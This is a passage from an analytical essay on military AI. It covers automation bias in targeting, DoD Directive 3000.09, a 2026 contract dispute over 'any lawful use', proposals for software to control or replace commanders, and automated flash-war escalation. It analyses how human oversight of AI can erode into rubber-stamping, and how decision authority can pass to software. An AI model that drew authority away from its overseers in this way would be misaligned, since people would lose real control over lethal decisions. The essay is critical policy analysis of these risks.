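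Better software can still reduce the total number of mistakes, even if reviewers become less careful. Suppose the software cuts its errors from 100 to 20 in every 1,000 targets, but reviewers relax and catch 20% of them instead of 60%. The number of errors that get through falls from 40 to 16, a 2.5-fold reduction, compared with a fivefold reduction in the software's own errors.

People can also wrongly reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that this happened in about 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the public's, but these figures are probably too high. The number of rounds counted is almost exactly what one would expect if it included rounds where the advice matched the participant's first answer, leaving nothing to change. A better example is the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. According to the paper, the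 ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overruled it under stress.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

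The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry report on the Tornado's loss found that the aircraft's equipment for identifying it as friendly had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so its crew could not see the wider air picture. Their training had stressed reacting quickly to generic threats over recognising false alarms. The humans in the loop therefore had some time, but lacked independent information and part of the competence they needed. Shared tracks of the sort JADC2 promises might have saved the aircraft, since other units knew where it was.

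A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot was largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust its software. The system was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Even one false alarm per 10,000 sorties would have meant about four false alarms, against nine real missiles. A crew trained to expect an attack would find it hard to keep in mind how likely a false alarm was with only a minute to decide.

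### Target lists in Gaza

The most disputed case concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said that Lavender was right about 90% of the time in a sample check.

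Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it takes 18,500 hours, or a year's work for roughly 10 people. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names would be wrong.

The Israeli military denied that it used an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, think the account that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

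No public record shows how long analysts spent, so that dispute remains open. But the second explanation would still be worrying. If commanders decide that a 10% chance of error is acceptable, an analyst who approves such targets is following the rules and may have no automation bias. Training analysts to be more sceptical would then do little good, because the commander's decision is the one that needs checking.

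### What the remedies cost in speed

A military can set limits in advance on where, when and against what a system may fire. Take the ship from earlier, whose crew has four seconds to decide about a missile flying at 1,000 metres per second and 60 seconds for one at 300. The captain could allow automatic fire only at objects faster than 500 metres per second. This rules out airliners, which cruise at about 250, though a friendly fighter flying unusually fast could still be in danger. The limit adds no delay at the moment of firing, and it leaves slower missiles to the crew, who have time to decide about them. But if the enemy finds out about the limit, they can overload the crew by sending many slower missiles.

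A commander can also save time by approving a whole class of actions in advance. If the commander rules on Monday that forces may attack any launcher preparing to fire, forces do not have to wait for approval on Thursday. If 200 strikes follow from one half-hour discussion, that is nine seconds per strike, but half an hour on a general rule may produce better judgement than 200 separate glances. The danger is that circumstances change after the approval, and by Thursday refugees may have camped beside the road the launchers use. If the approval expired daily, the commander would have to reconsider it, but this would require a short meeting every morning, and forces would have no authority to attack if the meeting were late.

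Sorting decisions by their stakes lets reviewers spend more time on the most serious ones. Suppose that, of the 1,000 decisions in an hour, 900 are to dismiss a possible target and 100 are to attack. If the 20 reviewers spend 20 seconds on each dismissal, they use five of their 20 hours of labour and have nine minutes left for each attack. They still review 1,000 decisions an hour, but each attack takes longer to clear, and they may dismiss a real launcher by mistake. Sorting also fails if it relies on the faulty data. A school that the database lists as a barracks will look like an easy case, so the sorting should take into account the age of the record as well as its label.

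A command can slow some steps on purpose. It might require recent imagery and a second source for every fixed target. At half an hour each, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours of work, which 50 analysts could finish in 10 hours. This wouldn't delay strikes on bridges or headquarters buildings if the analysts did the work before the war began, but applying the same rule to a launcher that leaves in three minutes would mean losing the target. A command could also hide the software's answer until the analyst has recorded their own, as in the West Point experiment. At one minute per picture, 1,000 pictures would take almost 17 hours of labour, so a command might do this only for a sample or for the most dangerous strikes.

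Training takes no time during a battle, but it takes experienced people away from other duties, and the evidence that it works is suggestive at best. The content of the training and the design of the screen both matter. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs make people verify the output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. These findings suggest that a paragraph of AI-written reasons beside each target would not be enough.

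Of these options, checking fixed targets slowly before a war seems to offer the best trade-off, because it can prevent grave mistakes and sacrifices very little. Limits set in advance work best for missile defence, where last-second approval would often come too late to help. Mobile targets near civilians are the hardest cases, because every option means either letting some launchers escape or accepting more risk to people nearby.

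### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the text in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. It does require realistic testing and a way for people to step in if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

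The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can pick and attack targets without further operator intervention. Senior officials must approve such weapons before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. A legislative text also collected by AGORA would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain the reasons.

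The directive is not a ban on autonomous weapons, though readers often take it for one. Michael Horowitz, who studied automation bias and ran the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities when the revision came out, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Some Pentagon leaders had treated the extra review as a barrier to building autonomous systems at all, according to Lawfare, and the revision was meant to clear up the confusion.

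Software like Maven falls largely outside the directive because it recommends targets and a person then approves them. The approval counts as operator intervention, whether the operator spends 10 minutes on the target or three seconds, so Maven and the weapon together do not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon system and the senior review does not apply. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific ways of testing it, although the ordinary rules of engagement still apply.

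CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should include the software that selects targets and directs weapons, because the decision to strike is increasingly made there. Its proposed wording covers any agent "capable of selecting and engaging targets without further intervention by a human operator". Read literally, this would still leave out software whose user clicks "approve" without looking. CSIS also says that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include Maven and many other systems. A rule that broad would need a way to avoid putting weather software through the same review as a targeting system.

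President Trump ordered a new revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. It also called for AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them as needed. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid rewrite could cut testing short or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. In the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article, still described the revision as forthcoming. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since, so the 2023 text remains the safest guide to the rules.

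The Pentagon also has general guidelines for responsible AI, which could fill some of the gap. But the office in charge of them had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were incomplete in April, according to a GAO review described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) adds that weapons projects do not always follow the guidelines closely.

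### The January 2026 strategy and "any lawful use"

The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 prioritizes speed. According to the Department of War, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system does what people want it to do. This judgment could be right for software that sorts spare parts, where a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo. It is much harder to defend for targeting, and the strategy does not specify how the balance should shift when a mistake could kill people.

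The strategy also lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and it creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is a Pentagon policy, so the board could apparently waive its requirements. The strategy does not mention the directive and may not have been intended to affect it, but the board's power shows how little protection an internal rule offers when leaders want to move faster.

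Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services, which means a supplier cannot forbid a use that the law permits. Anthropic rejected this wording to keep its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response in February and March, including the supply chain risk label, as "unprecedented coercive actions" against a prominent US technology firm.

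The phrase "any lawful use" caused a dispute because Directive 3000.09 bans no type of weapon. Under the directive, a fully autonomous weapon can be lawful if it passes review and complies with the laws of war, so the phrase would include weapons that Anthropic wanted to exclude. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the directive's definitions became part of the public argument.

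The case for the Pentagon's clause is that elected officials and the commanders under them should decide how to fight, within the law. Without it, an unelected company could restrict a mission, perhaps in the middle of a war. The June memorandum goes further and requires that no company be able to disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or to change it substantially without the government's approval. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

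The case for a supplier's limits is that the law is only a minimum and often lags behind technology. The company that built a model may also know better than its customers where it fails. A carmaker that thinks its brakes are unsafe above a certain speed does not have to sell the car to a racing team. But it can refuse the sale without trying to control how the team drives, and the Pentagon could reasonably respond to a limit it dislikes by buying elsewhere. That argument supports ending the contract, but it gives much less support to the supply chain label, which is a way to protect the military from suppliers that might endanger it.

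The Pentagon found other suppliers. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight AI companies for "lawful operational use" of their tools on classified networks, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026).

The bitter dispute had little bearing on hurried approvals. Anthropic's restriction covered weapons that act with no person involved, so it did not stop commanders from using Claude to summarise intelligence or rank targets, as long as somebody approved the strikes. To address the quality of approval, a contract would have to specify terms such as a minimum time for each review or a second source of information, and neither side is known to have proposed such a contract.

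### Who answers for a mistake

If a strike hits the wrong building, responsibility may be spread among a clerk who failed to update a record, a programmer who chose a threshold, an operator who approved the strike, and a commander who set the pace. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though recklessness is sometimes enough, and all four people may have lacked any of these. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons would cause deaths for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to such concerns.

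The opposite danger is that the operator takes the blame for a failure in a system they barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The operator with 3.6 seconds to decide is an obvious candidate. Everyone else can point out that a human made the final decision, so a weak approval step may protect the institution more than it protects civilians.

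One reply is that commanders can be held responsible for the mistakes their staff will predictably miss when rushed. A commander who demands 1,000 decisions an hour from 20 people knows, or should know, that each person has 72 seconds per decision. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction. If standing procedures tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them.

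This approach works even for a weapon that nobody controls in flight. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 by drones that had no link to their operators. The drones had been trained to seek out fuel canisters, and the canisters were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded close to three civilians running for shelter, killing them all. No operator chose where it exploded, but somebody had decided that the drones should target fuel canisters. Moffett argues that treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime, which puts the blame on a human decision made before the drones took off.

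Criminal responsibility is harder to establish when an order was lawful but carelessly checked. The commander may have had good reasons to hurry, and a court would have to distinguish an acceptable risk from a reckless one. The June memorandum keeps commanders "responsible and accountable" as AI improves, but that passage is mainly about free speech, privacy and unlawful surveillance, and offers little guidance on a mistaken strike. Governments can also owe compensation for unlawful attacks by their forces even if no individual is convicted. Compensation helps the victims' families but may not change how quickly the next commander acts.

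Software could make responsibility easier to trace than it was with paper and telephones. A system can record what an operator saw, for how many seconds, and which warnings somebody dismissed. If the log shows that an officer approved 300 targets in an hour, investigators can ask who assigned the officer that many. But the military owns the log, and the delay in releasing the Minab findings suggests that such a record would help little if nobody outside the chain of command could read it.

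## Could machines replace human commanders?

A commander who demands 1,000 decisions an hour is at least a person who can answer for that pace. A stronger claim about automation is that software could take over the commander's own work and direct the forces itself. Hardly anyone has set this out as a single argument, but its parts appear in official statements, military articles and critics' warnings:

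1. Combat will become too fast and complex for human thought.
2. Directing forces is largely allocation, meaning deciding which units do what, where and when.
3. Machines allocate forces better than people do.
4. A side that keeps people in that role will lose to a side that does not.

If all four premises are true, militaries will have to replace their commanders or risk defeat. Experiments and wars could disprove the premises about speed, skill and winning, but the premise that directing forces is largely allocation is mostly a claim about what command is. Even if software wrote better schedules than a staff does, no test could show that scheduling is all a commander does. Command also includes authority. A pilot flies into danger on an order because the law gives a particular person the right to issue it, and a government can dismiss that person if the order was foolish.

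The word "largely" also implies that part of the job is not allocation. If allocation took up 90% of a commander's time and software did all of it, the commander would still have to do the other 10%, which might include deciding whether to attack at all.

### Predicting replacement and advocating it

Lieutenant General Dennis Crall of the Joint Staff was talking about data when he said "JADC2 is about automating all of it," the official remark that sounds most like an argument that machines could replace human commanders. He went on to list sensors, data standards, cloud computing, predictive analytics and a network to carry the results. Breaking Defense's *J6 Says JADC2 Is A Strategy; Service Posture Reviews Coming* (2021), which quotes him, describes the aim as automating how commanders and forces get, analyse and share data.

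Crall had made the same point in late 2020. The 505th Command and Control Wing's *Joint All Domain Command Control Framework Belongs to Warfighters* quotes him as saying that sensor data arrive "in torrents", but "we can make decisions at speed if that information is refined". He came closer to the speed premise in June 2021, when he told reporters that hypersonic weapons and AI can shrink or eliminate the available time. Diplomatic Times' *PENTAGON Seeks Advanced Command, Control Solution To Link Data Networks To Warfighters* (2021) quotes him as saying that what was once an advantage may therefore have become a "war fighting necessity". He did not call for software to command in any of these remarks.

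Hoehn, writing for Congress, similarly warned that as formations mix more kinds of units from more domains, the complexity of controlling them "could potentially surpass the ability of human cognition". He expected algorithms to help people manage such forces, and asked how far commanders could trust those algorithms.

The phrase "robot generals" comes from a critic, Klare (2020), who predicted in *The Pentagon's Next Project* that JADC2 might eventually take over most of the work of American generals and their senior staff. He wrote that US strategists consider it essential to substitute machines for people at senior levels. His clearest example is an article in which two analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, suggested that an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" might be necessary to direct nuclear forces, though people would have chosen those responses beforehand. Klare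 also described an Army exercise in Germany in which software picked targets and matched weapons to them, and human commanders could choose whether to act. He wrote that the designers clearly intended commanders to leave everything to the machines in a real war, but this was his inference. In a later essay carried by Common Dreams, he acknowledged that Pentagon officials thought robot generals were still some time away.

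Klare predicted that machines would replace commanders because he wanted to prevent it. He urged Congress to question the programme and suggested that the major powers limit hypersonic missiles, which would weaken the speed premise by giving people more time. Chen Hanghui, the Chinese officer who wrote in 2016 that the human brain would have to give up most decisions to machines, came closer to accepting the argument. But recommending replacement, rather than only expecting it, would also require showing that avoiding defeat is worth whatever a country loses by handing over command.

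### Human command with machine control

Mosaic Warfare, a DARPA concept, offers a middle position. It would break up some large, expensive units into many smaller ones that commanders can combine in different ways, like tiles in a mosaic. For example, a frigate and several uncrewed vessels might replace a group of three destroyers. Such a force can do more than its opponent expects, which a paper from NIDS, a research institute of Japan's defence ministry, calls an "optionality advantage". However, its commanders also have far more units to direct.

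Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020), in *Mosaic Warfare*, a study that DARPA sponsored, proposed to handle this by separating command from control. People would command by setting aims and limits, and software would control by composing and directing the forces. An operation would go through these steps:

1. The commander decides on an overall approach and enters the tasks, with their place, timing, priority and acceptable risk. The commander also estimates the enemy's strength.
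2. Software identifies which units it can reach by radio, and the commander chooses which of them to make available.
3. The units bid for tasks according to their position, equipment and chance of success.
4. The software assembles groups of units, simulates what they might do, and proposes one or more courses of action.
5. The commander picks one, or changes the tasks and runs the software again.
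6. Orders go to the units, at first through a human staff and later from the software itself.

For example, a commander might ask for a coastal radar to be out of action for 20 minutes before dawn, accepting the loss of four drones but no crewed aircraft. The software would choose the drones, the jammer and the route.

The arrangement also changes who commands. Armies usually decide on a hierarchy and then try to build a network that supports it. Under Mosaic Warfare, command would depend on which communication links survive. If jamming split a force into three parts, the software would form three cells, each under an officer who could still reach the units in it. A lieutenant with no staff might suddenly command drones, a rocket battery and a patrol boat, and the software would do the work of a staff. Clark and colleagues thought ordinary mission command would work badly in this situation,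 because junior leaders without a staff make poor decisions or fall back on drilled tactics that an enemy can predict.

They tested the idea in three wargames set in about 2035. One team had a conventional US force and planned by hand. The other had a Mosaic force of roughly equal overall capability and a simple imitation of the control software, which offered three courses of action each turn. In the hardest game, against missiles and radars in East Africa, the Mosaic team achieved its objectives in two phases, while the conventional team had not done so in the third. The Mosaic team lost more units, but its losses cost less than a third as much as the other team's.

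These results are weak evidence that machine control wins battles. The winning side had different forces and more people as well as different software, so the games cannot isolate the software's effect. The enemy followed a script, and the designers assumed that engineers had solved the problems of supply, communications, autonomous vehicles and the control software. Delegating to people also produced some of the benefit of machine control. In the third game, the conventional team narrowed the gap in the number of actions by trusting its subordinate crews to work out their own tactics, until heavy losses forced it to plan in more detail.

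*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the Army Research Laboratory and an Army battle lab, proposes a partnership between people and software. The software would continuously generate and compare plans, and people would correct it by speaking, sketching, or marking part of a plan as bad. In one example, an officer tells the system to avoid trees because the enemy has booby-trapped them. The researchers rejected both software that merely assists people with their present tasks and software that replaces much of the staff.

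In Mosaic Warfare, a commander who dislikes a plan changes the tasks and asks for another, whereas the Army proposal lets people edit the plan directly. This takes more of their time but lets them add knowledge missing from the original tasks. McDowell and colleagues also noticed that some slow staff habits, such as repeating a plan aloud and rephrasing it, help officers understand one another well enough to act together when the radios fail. Software that removes those habits to save time may therefore weaken an understanding the force needs. Yet they too expected technology to take over more of the subtasks over time, so the division of work between people and machines is not permanent.

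### Prediction and judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay reject the premise that command is largely allocation. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as where a convoy will be at noon. Judgement sets the payoffs, such as how many civilian deaths would make an attack on the convoy unacceptable. They argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which makes judgement more valuable, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

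If software predicts that an enemy will use 50 bridges instead of five, someone has to make a decision about each of the 50, and those bridges may also carry food to a city. Whether software can make those decisions depends on how much good data it has and how clearly people can state what they want.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Goals are easy to define | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when software attacks the wrong target |
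| Judgement is difficult | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Goldfarb and Lindsay allow an important exception. If people can specify their judgement in advance, software can apply it to thousands of cases, as with the pre-approved rule for attacking missile launchers. Their theory therefore permits a great deal of automation.

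Another reply is that judgement itself may be predictable, which seriously challenges the idea that machines must stop at prediction. A system trained on 500 of an admiral's decisions might predict the next one correctly 95% of the time, and today's language models can infer what people want from a few sentences. But the system's errors would probably include the most unusual cases. Even a correct prediction would not give it the admiral's authority, just as predicting a citizen's vote does not give a pollster the right to cast it.

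Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, expect an opponent who cannot beat the software at its task to change the task, perhaps by hiding among civilians or turning an ally against the war. For such reasons, they expect AI to bring more uncertainty and controversy to war. Commanders would then have to revise their aims more often, because aims set earlier in the war would no longer fit.

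### Whether AI can reason about war

*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023) makes a more radical objection, that AI uses the wrong kind of logic for command. Induction generalises from past cases, while abduction looks for the best explanation of a particular set of facts. Suppose an enemy brigade stops using its radios. A commander using induction might expect an attack, because 40 of the last 50 brigades to go silent attacked within a day. A commander using abduction might infer that this brigade has run out of generator fuel, because an air strike hit its fuel convoy yesterday. Hunter and Bowen argue that war requires abduction, that machine learning relies on induction, and that more data or computing power cannot turn one into the other.

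This argument does not justify its inference from how a system learns to what it can do. A model that learned from statistical patterns can still propose several explanations for a silent radio and identify the evidence that would distinguish them. Models in 2026 routinely do this when tracing faults in large programs, and they have solved mathematical problems that require inventing a new construction. The claim that AI cannot reason this way in principle now looks very weak.

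Hunter and Bowen also identify undecidability as the biggest hurdle, meaning that some problems have no procedure that always gives the right answer. They cite a proof that the card game *Magic: The Gathering* contains such problems. But nobody has a general procedure for winning a war either, so human generals have to act on imperfect estimates, and software could do the same.

A narrower version of their objection is still strong. AI has advanced fastest on problems whose answers people or computers can check. A programmer can test a repaired program by running it, and a mathematician can check a proof. But the reason the brigade went silent may stay unknown until it attacks, and by then the general has already moved the reserves. A model's success on checkable problems is therefore limited evidence of how well it would understand an enemy who is trying to mislead it.

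Software also doesn't have to match a great general to be useful. If an exhausted major would otherwise write the plan, the software should be compared with that major. In DASH-3, the best tool produced valid plans about twice as often as people did. But the goals were already stated in the problems, so the result supports the premise about allocation far better than any claim about strategy.

### Command as collective work

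Replacing only the general with a machine would leave most of the work of a headquarters to its staff. The sociologist Anthony King divided command into defining the mission, managing it and motivating people, and argued in *Command* (2019) that generals now share much of the management with deputies and staff. A division headquarters may have hundreds of people who collect reports, settle disputes between units, negotiate with allies and warn the general when a plan will not work.

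Goldfarb and Lindsay use the same three-part division. They think AI can offer little help with defining a mission and some help with managing it, but cannot replace a leader who gives soldiers a shared purpose. That last task may shrink if drones make up most of a force, though leaders would still need to give the crews who launch and repair the drones a reason to fight.

Collective command can also make gradual replacement easier. A headquarters can give software the fuel calculations this year, the flight schedule next year and the first draft of the plan the year after, without ever having to replace a general. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), a study of British command based on interviews and earlier research, expects adoption to be uneven and AI to change how command posts work and how soldiers see their own role. Those changes could matter a great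 deal even if the general keeps the title.

### Mission command and practice

Junior officers may lose decision-making authority before generals do. Commanders historically delegated because they were too far from the fighting to direct it themselves. *Mission (Command) Complete* (McGiffin, 2024) argues that AI and better networks remove much of the delay that made delegation necessary, and that the military will have to modify mission command to get the full benefit of JADC2. Brookings' *Tactical Generals* describes how a general can already watch through a drone's camera and send orders to the lowest-level troops in real time. If software also handles the details that once overwhelmed the general, a captain at the front may have few decisions left to make.

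Automation could also encourage delegation. Software that gives a lieutenant the planning ability of a staff makes it safer to delegate to them, which is why an article in War on the Rocks treats Mosaic Warfare and mission command as natural partners. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* suggests that Western armies may be particularly well placed to use AI because they already delegate. Whether automation centralises command or encourages delegation probably depends on the task. Rules for missile defence are easy to write centrally, while a patrol in an unfamiliar town will keep meeting situations no rule covers.

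Automation could also give future commanders less practice at planning. Suppose a captain used to plan 100 attacks in exercises before commanding a battalion, and now plans 10 and reviews 90 plans written by software. Reviewing teaches some of the same lessons, but someone who has never built a plan may not notice what is missing from one. McDowell and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional sergeant who first checks the software's labels, then analyses its plans, and finally adjusts them, but seems never to write a plan from scratch.

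The damage to officers' skills would appear late, because the generals of the 2040s are junior officers now. An army could protect those skills by running, say, two of every 10 exercise days without planning software, which might also help it prepare for jamming. Those days would look inefficient while the network worked, but officers would need the practice if it failed.

### Three levels of decision

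The argument for replacing human commanders is mostly sound in the last seconds of missile defence, because the crew has almost no time, the aim of protecting the ship is clear, and computers calculate intercepts better than people. Goldfarb and Lindsay's table still gives a reason for caution, since engineers know much about how missiles fly but have few recordings of real attacks in crowded skies. The software also replaces only the decision to fire. The captain still sets the limits on automatic fire, and someone else decided to send the ship there.

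Allocating forces across a whole theatre is a harder case. Suppose a commander has 12 identical air-defence batteries to divide among six sites, which can be done in 6,188 ways. Software could test each one against 1,000 simulated attacks, and if each simulation took a hundredth of a second, 100 processors would finish in about 10 minutes. No staff could do this by hand. The commander probably has hours or days, so speed matters less than Hoehn's point about complexity. The premise that machines allocate better is probably true here, if the simulations are realistic.

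The best way to allocate batteries depends on the value of the sites they defend. Suppose the software's preferred plan leaves an ally's capital undefended, and the United States would expect to lose 20 aircraft on the ground. Keeping two batteries at the capital raises the expected loss to 26. That comparison is useful, but whether the ally's confidence is worth six more aircraft is a political question, and the ally might close its ports if its capital is left undefended. Theatre-wide allocation therefore suits human command with machine control. Much of the planning staff could lose its present work, but the commander would still have to choose and defend the priorities.

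The argument fails for campaign aims. Leaders deciding whether to seize an island, force a negotiation or end a war are choosing what the allocation is for, so better allocation cannot settle the choice. The premise about winning also fails, because a side wins or loses only in relation to what it wanted. If software set the aim of holding one harbour and achieved it, the government might still consider the war a disaster. Critics judged the war with Iran a failure on the president's own terms, despite the pace of the strikes.

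AI could still help leaders think about aims. It could point out that two goals conflict, or that a plan relies on an ally who has already refused to help. In 2020, Clark and colleagues had only narrow AI in mind, and they described a system that chose its own tasks, wrote the orders and approved the plan as an example of general AI. AI agents can now draft tasks and compare plans, so it is increasingly policy that keeps such a system from commanding. Leaders can change a policy much faster than engineers could once have built the system.

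### How authority can pass to software

Software could increasingly determine what a military does even if human commanders keep their legal authority. Hoehn distinguishes who commands from how they do it, and warns that the two become harder to tell apart when algorithms recommend actions to commanders who do not understand the information or process behind them. McGiffin expects machines to gradually take over more of the decision loop as they get better at producing what commanders want. In an essay for CSIS, James Johnson predicts that the line between machine prediction and human judgement will increasingly blur.

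The Mosaic wargames show how machines might begin to replace commanders. Players "tended to accept" the software's plans "without significant question or analysis", although the software was a crude imitation with no real simulation behind it. They did question some unusual plans and asked what each unit contributed, which the software could not explain. They compared the options by focusing on a single score, which did not truly measure the force's capability. Automation bias may be weaker when lives are at stake, but time pressure would be greater than in a game.

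Under the rules, commanders who rejected a plan could not write their own. They had to change the tasks and run the software again, because the designers wanted to keep them from returning to predictable habits. In a real battle, if each new run and review took 15 minutes and the enemy was due to move in 20, a commander could reject only one plan. The commander might then reasonably accept a mediocre plan every time, and the software's plans would determine how the force fought.

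Even a good partnership can narrow what a commander considers. In another story by McDowell and colleagues, a major under attack receives three plans ranked by expected success and studies only the top two. The major chooses between them based on predictions about which other units will receive the same options, and admits to not fully understanding part of the system. The story is meant to be encouraging, and the plan goes well, but the major has no independent way to check the rankings.

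Buying equipment can make it hard to reverse the transfer of command to machines. Clark and colleagues estimated that shifting 10% of planned procurement would provide more than $100 billion for smaller units, and acknowledged that staffs would struggle to manage so many without automated control. An admiral with 10 ships can switch off the planning software and use the telephone, but one with 300 uncrewed vessels may not be able to, even if nobody decided to put software in charge. Clark and colleagues' proposal would keep most of the existing force, which limits this danger as long as officers can still direct that force without the software. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes a similar shift in the Pentagon's rapid adoption of commercial AI, which it calls a reconfiguration of decision-making authority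 because AI now filters the knowledge on which people act.

Commanders have long relied on experts whose work they could not check themselves. In June 1944 General Eisenhower delayed the Normandy landings by a day on the advice of meteorologists, after spending weeks comparing their practice forecasts with the weather that followed. That record gave him good reason to trust them, and a similar one could justify relying on software for fuel deliveries or missile intercepts, which engineers can test thousands of times. Nobody has such a record for a campaign against a major power, and simulations cannot fully provide one.

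A headquarters could test how much authority it still has by asking a small staff to write one plan in 20 without seeing the software's version. The commander would then compare the two. This would take some time and a few skilled people, and the software's plan might usually be better. But if the staff could no longer produce a plan worth comparing, the commander would be approving the software's plans with no real alternative.

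## Escalation when both sides automate

A commander who has no real alternative to approving software's plans may face an opponent in the same position. If both sides have also authorised their systems to respond automatically, the systems could react to each other faster than either government could intervene. Writers on military AI call this a flash war. There is no public record of one, so the evidence comes from financial markets, military doctrine and simulated crises.

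### How a flash war could start

Suppose a Blue fleet and a Red fleet are 100 kilometres apart during a crisis, and neither government wants to fight. Commanders on both sides have approved certain automatic responses in self-defence.

1. A Blue drone loses its navigation signal and drifts toward the Red fleet.
2. Red's software points a targeting radar at the drone.
3. Blue's software classifies the radar signal as preparation to fire, and jams it.
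4. Red's software classifies the jamming as the start of an attack, and launches a missile at the jammer.
5. Blue's software detects the missile and fires at the ship that launched it.

Each response is meant to protect somebody, but if each takes five seconds, the fleets are at war 20 seconds after the drone goes astray. The officers on watch may still be dealing with the lost drone at that point.

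The errors in this example come from ambiguous signals. Jamming can protect a drone or clear the way for bombers, so the software has to estimate which is more likely. Suppose 90% of attacks begin with jamming, but an opponent with no plan to attack also jams in 5% of encounters. If 1% of encounters are attacks, the chance that jamming means an attack is about 15%, by Bayes' theorem. If engineers trained the software on exercises in which half of all encounters were attacks, it would estimate the chance at 95%.

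Automation can also change what a signal means. If the opponent installs jammers that switch on automatically in half of all harmless encounters, the true chance of an attack when jamming is detected falls to about 2%. Software that nobody has updated would still calculate the old, higher probability.

A conflict escalates when the two sides' responses are, on balance, stronger than the moves they answer, whatever the speed. Suppose Blue answers each Red move with one *a* times as strong, and Red answers each Blue move with one *b* times as strong. Each pair of moves multiplies the intensity by *ab*, so the conflict grows if *ab* is more than 1 and dies down if it is less. If both factors are 1.2, ten moves make the conflict about six times as intense. Those moves take 50 seconds at five seconds each, but at an hour each they take 10 hours, and the two governments could talk after the second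 move. Automation therefore makes escalation more dangerous mainly by removing the time people would have to notice the pattern and change their response.

### The stock market comparison

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or 9%, below its previous close. The two federal market regulators traced this "flash crash" to the interaction of several trading programs at a time when investors were already nervous.

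One program was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its operators had set it to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

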